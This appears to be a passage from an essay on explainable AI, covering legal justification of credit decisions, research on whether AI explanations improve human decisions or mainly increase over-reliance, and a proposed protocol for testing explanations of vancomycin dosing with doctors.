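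Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that, from 21 July 2026, the Bureau's rules no longer support claims of *disparate impact*, in which an applicant objects that a seemingly neutral criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage. None of the three main changes that the law firm lists concerns the duty to send notices. But an applicant from a group that has to move often now has a weaker basis for objecting if they learn that the lender counts years at an address.

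### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that consumers are entitled to a justification, which the usual technical explanations do not provide. Górski distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the applicable law and the reasoning that connects them, but is not expected to report the mental process behind the ruling. Nor can the judge simply write that an expert has decided the matter. A bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard. If it reports that an applicant's age contributed 40% to a refusal, it still has not said whether a bank may consider age at all.

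This is a legal version of the problem Clancey found with MYCIN, whose explanations were accurate but left students wondering why a rule was right. The lender's letter likewise tells the applicant that her time at her address counted, but not why it should. Górski points to a provision of the Consumer Credit Directive that limits credit assessments to relevant information about a person's income, expenses and other economic circumstances. Whether years at an address qualify is debatable, but the applicant could raise that objection only if she knew of the provision. If the lender had to justify each criterion in the letter, it would have to address the question openly.

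However, she also needs an accurate account of the decision so that she knows the lender used her address. Suppose the lender's model also marks down certain postcodes where most residents belong to one ethnic minority, and this decided the outcome. The lender could still write a lawful and convincing justification based on her modest income and missed payment. It would conceal the actual reason even though every statement in it was true.

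In the test on law students, the nearest counterfactual for both of the black students in the published examples included a change of race. In one case that Wachter and colleagues report, the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 on the entrance exam and been white. The student cannot follow this as advice, but it is very useful evidence that the model depended on race. A justification that cited only the student's exam result would have left that out. A counterfactual that doesn't mention race cannot show that the model ignores race, because the search may have found a smaller change first. To check, an auditor has to change race alone and run the model again.

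The comparison with judges also has limits. A higher court can review a judge's reasons, and people expect the judge to follow them in the next similar case. The lender's letter justifying a refusal has no effect on the formula, which will score the next applicant as before. A lender can also rerun its model in seconds with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge. Because the lender can inspect the actual reasons for a decision, it has less excuse for settling for a justification.

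Górski proposes giving a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, which is less radical than the title suggests. The paper itself mentions that an explanation can give people evidence of age discrimination to use in court. The lender should first establish what produced the decision, and only then ask whether that was a good and lawful reason. The letter to the applicant should also include a sentence that begins "We count years at your address because". If the lender cannot complete that sentence with a lawful reason, it should remove the address from the formula and recalculate her score.

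## Testing whether the explanation helps people

A lender's letter can be accurate and easy to read, yet applicants may still overlook the sentence that invites them to dispute a missed payment. Finding out requires giving people the letter and seeing what they do. Research on explanations often omits this kind of test. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, assessed 221 articles for a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) and excluded 83 because they did not measure how well people performed a task. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviews 20 studies of AI that reads medical images at the bedside or in the clinic. Two of them showed explanations to clinical staff, but none of the 20 tested whether staff understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them.

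### Five kinds of test

The table starts with the cheapest test and ends with the one closest to real use.

| Test | What researchers measure | What a good result shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic score | Whether the output changes when a program removes the named concepts | The explanation fits the model | People may not understand it |
| Stated preference | Which explanation people like or find clearer | People are willing to read it | They may misread it, or trust a wrong answer |
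| Predicting the output | Whether people can tell what the model will do in a new case | They have learned something about the model | They may not use this knowledge when they decide |
| Spotting errors | Whether people notice wrong outputs | They can recognise bad advice | They may reject good advice too |
| Decisions in the real task | Whether end users decide better in their own work | The explanation helps these users with this task | Other users or tasks may differ |

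Automatic scores need no participants, so a developer can compare dozens of methods overnight. Elisha and colleagues use two scores to check the direction that represents a concept inside an image network. One measures how closely that direction matches the network's activations for pictures of the concept, and the other how closely it matches the direction that raises the network's score for a class. High values are a good reason to run a test with people, but they don't measure whether a birdwatcher understands "yellow beak" or needs to hear about it.

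An explanation that succeeds in one test may fail in another. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the people who were best at predicting the model's answers did not make better use of those answers. *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with proxy tasks, which are artificial tasks such as predicting the AI's answer, and subjective measures, such as trust and preference. Neither predicted how well people performed when they had to make the actual decision.

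Testing whether an explanation improves people's decisions cannot replace testing whether it accurately describes how the AI reached its own. An explanation that always cites creatinine as the main reason might improve doctors' decisions in a trial where creatinine happened to matter in most cases, then mislead them about a later group of patients in which it didn't.

### What a preference can establish

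*TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explains what a video model has recognised. The system follows moving points from frame to frame, groups similar paths and treats each group as a concept. It shows each unnamed concept to the viewer as a typical path drawn over the video, such as the repeated up-and-down movement of someone doing pull-ups.

Fifty people recruited online compared TraCE's explanations with two alternatives, one that described motion in words and one that used sequences of body poses. In each comparison, participants saw a video, a question about it, the model's answer and two explanations, and chose the explanation that better helped them understand the answer. They preferred TraCE in 70.4% of 250 comparisons with the descriptions in words and in 85.6% of 250 comparisons with the pose sequences.

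This is a careful preference study. The researchers hid the names of the methods, showed the same number of concepts on each side and used only cases where both models gave the same correct answer, so participants' preferences could not depend on which model was right. The result supports the idea that some concepts are easier to show than to name, although better wording might have narrowed the gap.

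Because every answer was correct, the study cannot show whether people would have noticed a wrong one. An explanation that made any answer look convincing might have won just as many votes. Participants also only had to judge the explanation, not use it.

Another experiment by the researchers is more informative because it included explanations that people should reject. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well a concept matched the motion in four video clips. In some questions, the researchers replaced the correct concept with a random one.

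| Kind of concept | Rating with the correct concept | Rating with a random concept |
|---|---|---|
| Paths (TraCE) | 4.22 | 2.67 |
| Body poses | 2.52 | 2.55 |
| Words | 2.27 | 1.86 |

People who understand a concept should give a lower rating when it doesn't fit. Participants did so for the paths, but for the poses they apparently could not tell a correct concept from a random one. Any preference study can replace some correct concepts with random ones with little extra work.

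The evidence that TraCE is faithful comes from automatic tests. On one set of video questions, removing the top-contributing 5% of motion concepts reduced accuracy by 40.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for random concepts. On another set, the drops were 11.9 and 4.3 points. So the model depends on these concepts. People like seeing them, but we don't yet know whether they help anyone catch the model's mistakes.

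### When accuracy rises but people catch fewer errors

*Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A single accuracy figure can hide a failure to overrule wrong answers. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. People see each answer, with or without an explanation, and then make their own decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
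|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases): people follow it | 60 | 72 |
| AI right (80 cases): people overrule it | 20 | 8 |
| AI wrong (20 cases): people follow it | 8 | 16 |
| AI wrong (20 cases): people overrule it | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 12 = 72 | 72 + 4 = 76 |

With the explanations, people make 76 correct decisions instead of 72, but they catch only 4 of the AI's errors instead of 12. They would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer the AI gave. If a study reported only accuracy, the explanations would look like a success.

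The explanations mainly made people agree with the AI more. Without explanations, people followed 75% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they followed 90% and 80%. The gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 10, so people had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had followed 72 of the right answers, as they did with explanations, and still caught 12 errors, as they did without them, they would have made 84 correct decisions, compared with the AI's 80.

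Whether such explanations raise people's accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If people followed right and wrong answers at the same rates but the AI were right in only 50 cases, explanations would lower their accuracy from 67.5% to 55%. Explanations would raise accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 73% of the time. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look helpful or harmful by choosing cases that are easier or harder for the AI.

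One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other. In the example, explanations stop people from rejecting 12 right answers but lead them to accept 8 wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations do more harm than good. That is likely when the answer is a dose that could damage a patient's kidneys.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found in experiments that explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations, even when the recommendations were wrong. They point out that earlier studies with favourable results usually used AI systems much more accurate than the people they advised. Almost anything that makes people agree more often with such a system will raise their accuracy.

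Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations by the language model GPT-4o. Their 320 participants judged whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups (p = 0.44). With explanations, people followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. The model was right in roughly 67–76% of cases, so the gains and losses in accuracy from following it more often may have cancelled out. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

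The harm can be larger when people know little about the subject. DHInsights reports on an experiment in which lay people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI system's help. Explanations by a language model improved their accuracy by 13.4% when the system was right, but accuracy fell by 21.1% when the system was wrong, the largest decline with any form of support tested.

### Two trials of concept bottleneck models

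Concept bottleneck models should make errors easier to catch, because users can correct a wrong concept and get a new answer. Koh and colleagues had only simulated these corrections. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with people in two trials, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*.

The first trial involved 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten images as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70% of the images in the trial. All participants saw the concepts and could change them with sliders, and half also saw saliency maps.

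Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders to change concepts. They made 93 changes, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. Doctors who changed concepts diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. Those with saliency maps did better than those without (81.7% against 75.0%), but with so few people this could be chance (one-tailed p = 0.09). The trial had no group without concepts and did not measure how well the doctors diagnosed these images on their own, so it cannot show whether the concepts helped them.

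When the doctors left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time. When they changed a concept, they had agreed with its original diagnosis only 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that doctors who did not use the sliders trusted the model too much, since it was right on only 70% of the images. They may be right, but doctors probably used the sliders when something already looked wrong, so the model may have been right more often on the images they left alone. In that case, agreeing with it was reasonable.

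The second trial was larger and had better comparison groups. Furby and colleagues asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play 15 games of Blackjack, a card game in which the player tries to get close to 21 without going over. A model recommended a move in every game except the first. The model's concepts were facts such as the total value of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Accuracy was the share of moves that matched a standard strategy guide, so luck did not affect it.

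Half the participants used a model that had chosen the best move for 98.9% of its test images. The other half used one that had done so for only 81.3%, because the researchers had trained it on cards whose aces and sevens looked different. Within each half, one group saw only the recommended move, a second also saw the concepts, a third could change the concepts, and a fourth could change them and also saw saliency maps.

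| Support | Accuracy with the better model | Accuracy with the worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Could change concepts but did not | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Changed concepts | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Had saliency maps, did not change concepts | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Had saliency maps, changed concepts | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Seeing the concepts improved accuracy (one-tailed p = 0.042). A one-tailed test looks for a difference in only one direction, here an improvement. Explanations can also do harm, so a two-tailed test would have been more suitable. It would give a p-value of about 0.08, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. Even the most accurate group, at 91.0%, scored well below the 98.9% its model achieved alone.

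Furby and colleagues found no significant gain from changing concepts when they compared people who changed them with people who could not (p = 0.27) or with people who could but did not (p = 0.195). The accuracy figures do suggest a benefit with the worse model, which made more mistakes for people to correct. With the better model, 73 of the 84 changes were experiments with the sliders rather than straightforward corrections.

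Such experiments can teach people how the model works, but they also produce new recommendations from false facts. A player who sets the hand to 15 when it is really 17 will see the right move for 15. Players who changed a concept agreed with the model's final recommendation 83.3% of the time, compared with 77.1% for moves where nobody changed anything. With the better model, agreeing more often did not make them more accurate, which Furby and colleagues interpret as over-trust. An interface could reduce the risk by keeping the original recommendation on the screen and labelling the new one "if the hand were 15".

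Human corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answer. Furby and colleagues think people and models may rely on different concepts, so a doctor can spend time correcting a concept that hardly affects the model's diagnosis. Showing how much each concept affects the diagnosis would help the doctor choose which to check.

Most of this did not show up in the questionnaires at the end. On a scale from 0 to 1, Blackjack players with the better model rated its explanations 0.78 if they had seen concepts and 0.74 if they had seen no explanation.

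### The evidence from many studies

Haag's meta-analysis covers 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options, such as two diagnoses. It expresses each result as a standardised difference:

> effect = (average score with explanations − average score without them) ÷ typical spread of people's scores

People performed 0.52 standard deviations better with AI support and explanations than with no support, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than with AI support without explanations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, these effects are about five points and one point. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer rather than the explanation.

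Even the one-point estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from excluding participants afterwards. The extra effect of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference, but Haag compared similar cases, counterfactuals and lists of influential features, so the analysis gives little evidence about explanations built from a profession's own concepts. The average could also be near zero because explanations help in some tasks and harm in others.

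Reviews in medicine give mixed evidence that explanations help clinicians. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnoses with explanations. Most of these studies compared clinicians' performance before and after. If clinicians received the AI's answer and the explanation together, this comparison cannot separate their effects. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* lists 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. In some studies, an explanation of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust, as a good explanation should.

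The 2025 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues is among the more promising, because it tested dermatologists, who became more accurate with explanations in their own terms. But they diagnosed the same 16 images twice, first with only the AI's prediction and later with explanations, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images a second time. A group that saw only the prediction both times would have shown how much. Haag excluded studies in which the same people tried several kinds of support, because what they learn from one can carry over to the next.

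Explanations may work better when people find out whether they were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. This standard is harder to meet than Haag's. In the example with 100 questions, people answer 76 correctly with explanations and 72 without them, but the AI alone answers 80 correctly.

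In studies with explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 on a scale like Haag's. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the range of uncertainty included no benefit. This may be because feedback teaches people which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. However, only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none randomly assigned people to receive it, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Marusich's participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, but explanations did not make them more accurate. They made only 20 decisions each, which may not have been enough practice.

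*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares several forms of AI support and concludes that the best form depends on the task. A hospital therefore has to run its own test and cannot rely on a good result from another department or system.

### A test protocol

The test should measure whether readers take the steps that the designers expect, which designers can list with the catalogue by Mansi and colleagues.

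| Reader | Task in the test | Comparison | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Find a fault that a colleague has planted in the dosing system | The usual debugging tools alone | Engineers take as long as before, or repair the wrong part |
| Doctor | Choose doses for patients from past records | The recommended dose alone | Doctors accept more wrong doses |
| Refused applicant | Read a letter based on a record with one mistake | A letter that gives only the main reason | Applicants dispute the mistake no more often, or plan steps that would not get them the loan |

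For the doctors, the hospital could run the test as follows.

**Comparison groups.** The study should randomly assign each doctor to just one of four groups. The first group chooses doses without AI, the second sees only the recommended dose, and the third sees the dose and the explanation. The fourth sees the dose and a general text about vancomycin that is as long as the explanation. The difference between the second and third groups is the effect of the explanation. The fourth group shows whether any reassuring text would have had the same effect.

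The test should include cases where the AI is wrong. To avoid putting patients at risk, it should use past records for which a panel of pharmacists has agreed on acceptable doses. If each doctor sees 40 records, the system's dose should be wrong in about ten, and the doctors should not know how many. The errors should be ones the system really made. The explanation should be able to reveal some of them, such as those caused by an unrecorded dialysis treatment, but not others, such as those caused by swapped blood samples. If doctors catch more of the first kind with the explanation but overlook more of the second, the explanation has made them check only what it mentions.

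Because the test contains more errors than the ward does, the hospital has to adjust the result:

> accuracy on the ward = share of doses the AI gets right × share of those cases doctors get right + share of doses the AI gets wrong × share of those cases doctors get right

A doctor who overrules a wrong dose can still choose another wrong one, whereas someone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is left with the right one. The hospital should therefore record the final dose as well as whether the doctor accepted or rejected the suggested one.

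The participants should be real end users, in this case doctors who prescribe vancomycin. They should use their normal record system and have about as much time as they have on the ward. Students or online workers can help find confusing sentences beforehand. The doctors should learn the correct dose after each case only if they would also find out on the ward, because feedback may change how well explanations work.

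**The test needs enough wrong cases.** Suppose doctors who see only the dose catch 60% of the errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%, the test needs about 390 judgments of wrong doses in each group. If each doctor judges ten wrong doses, that means 39 doctors per group, plus somewhat more because one doctor's judgments tend to be similar. Few hospitals can manage this alone, but several could share a test, or leave out the first and fourth groups. A test with a dozen doctors can detect a large fall, such as one from 60% to 20%, but not a moderate one.

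The hospital should publish its analysis plan and its criteria for failure before the first doctor takes part. It could decide that the explanation fails if doctors who see it accept more wrong doses than doctors who see only the recommendation, even if their overall accuracy is higher. By this rule, the explanations in the example with 100 questions fail, because people accepted 16 wrong answers instead of 8. The explanation should also fail if it doesn't increase the share of acceptable final doses by some minimum, such as three percentage points. Designers can use ratings of trust and clarity to rewrite a failed explanation, but the hospital should not pass it because of good ratings. If the test is too small to rule out a harmful increase in accepted errors, the result is inconclusive, and the hospital should extend the test before using the explanation on the ward.
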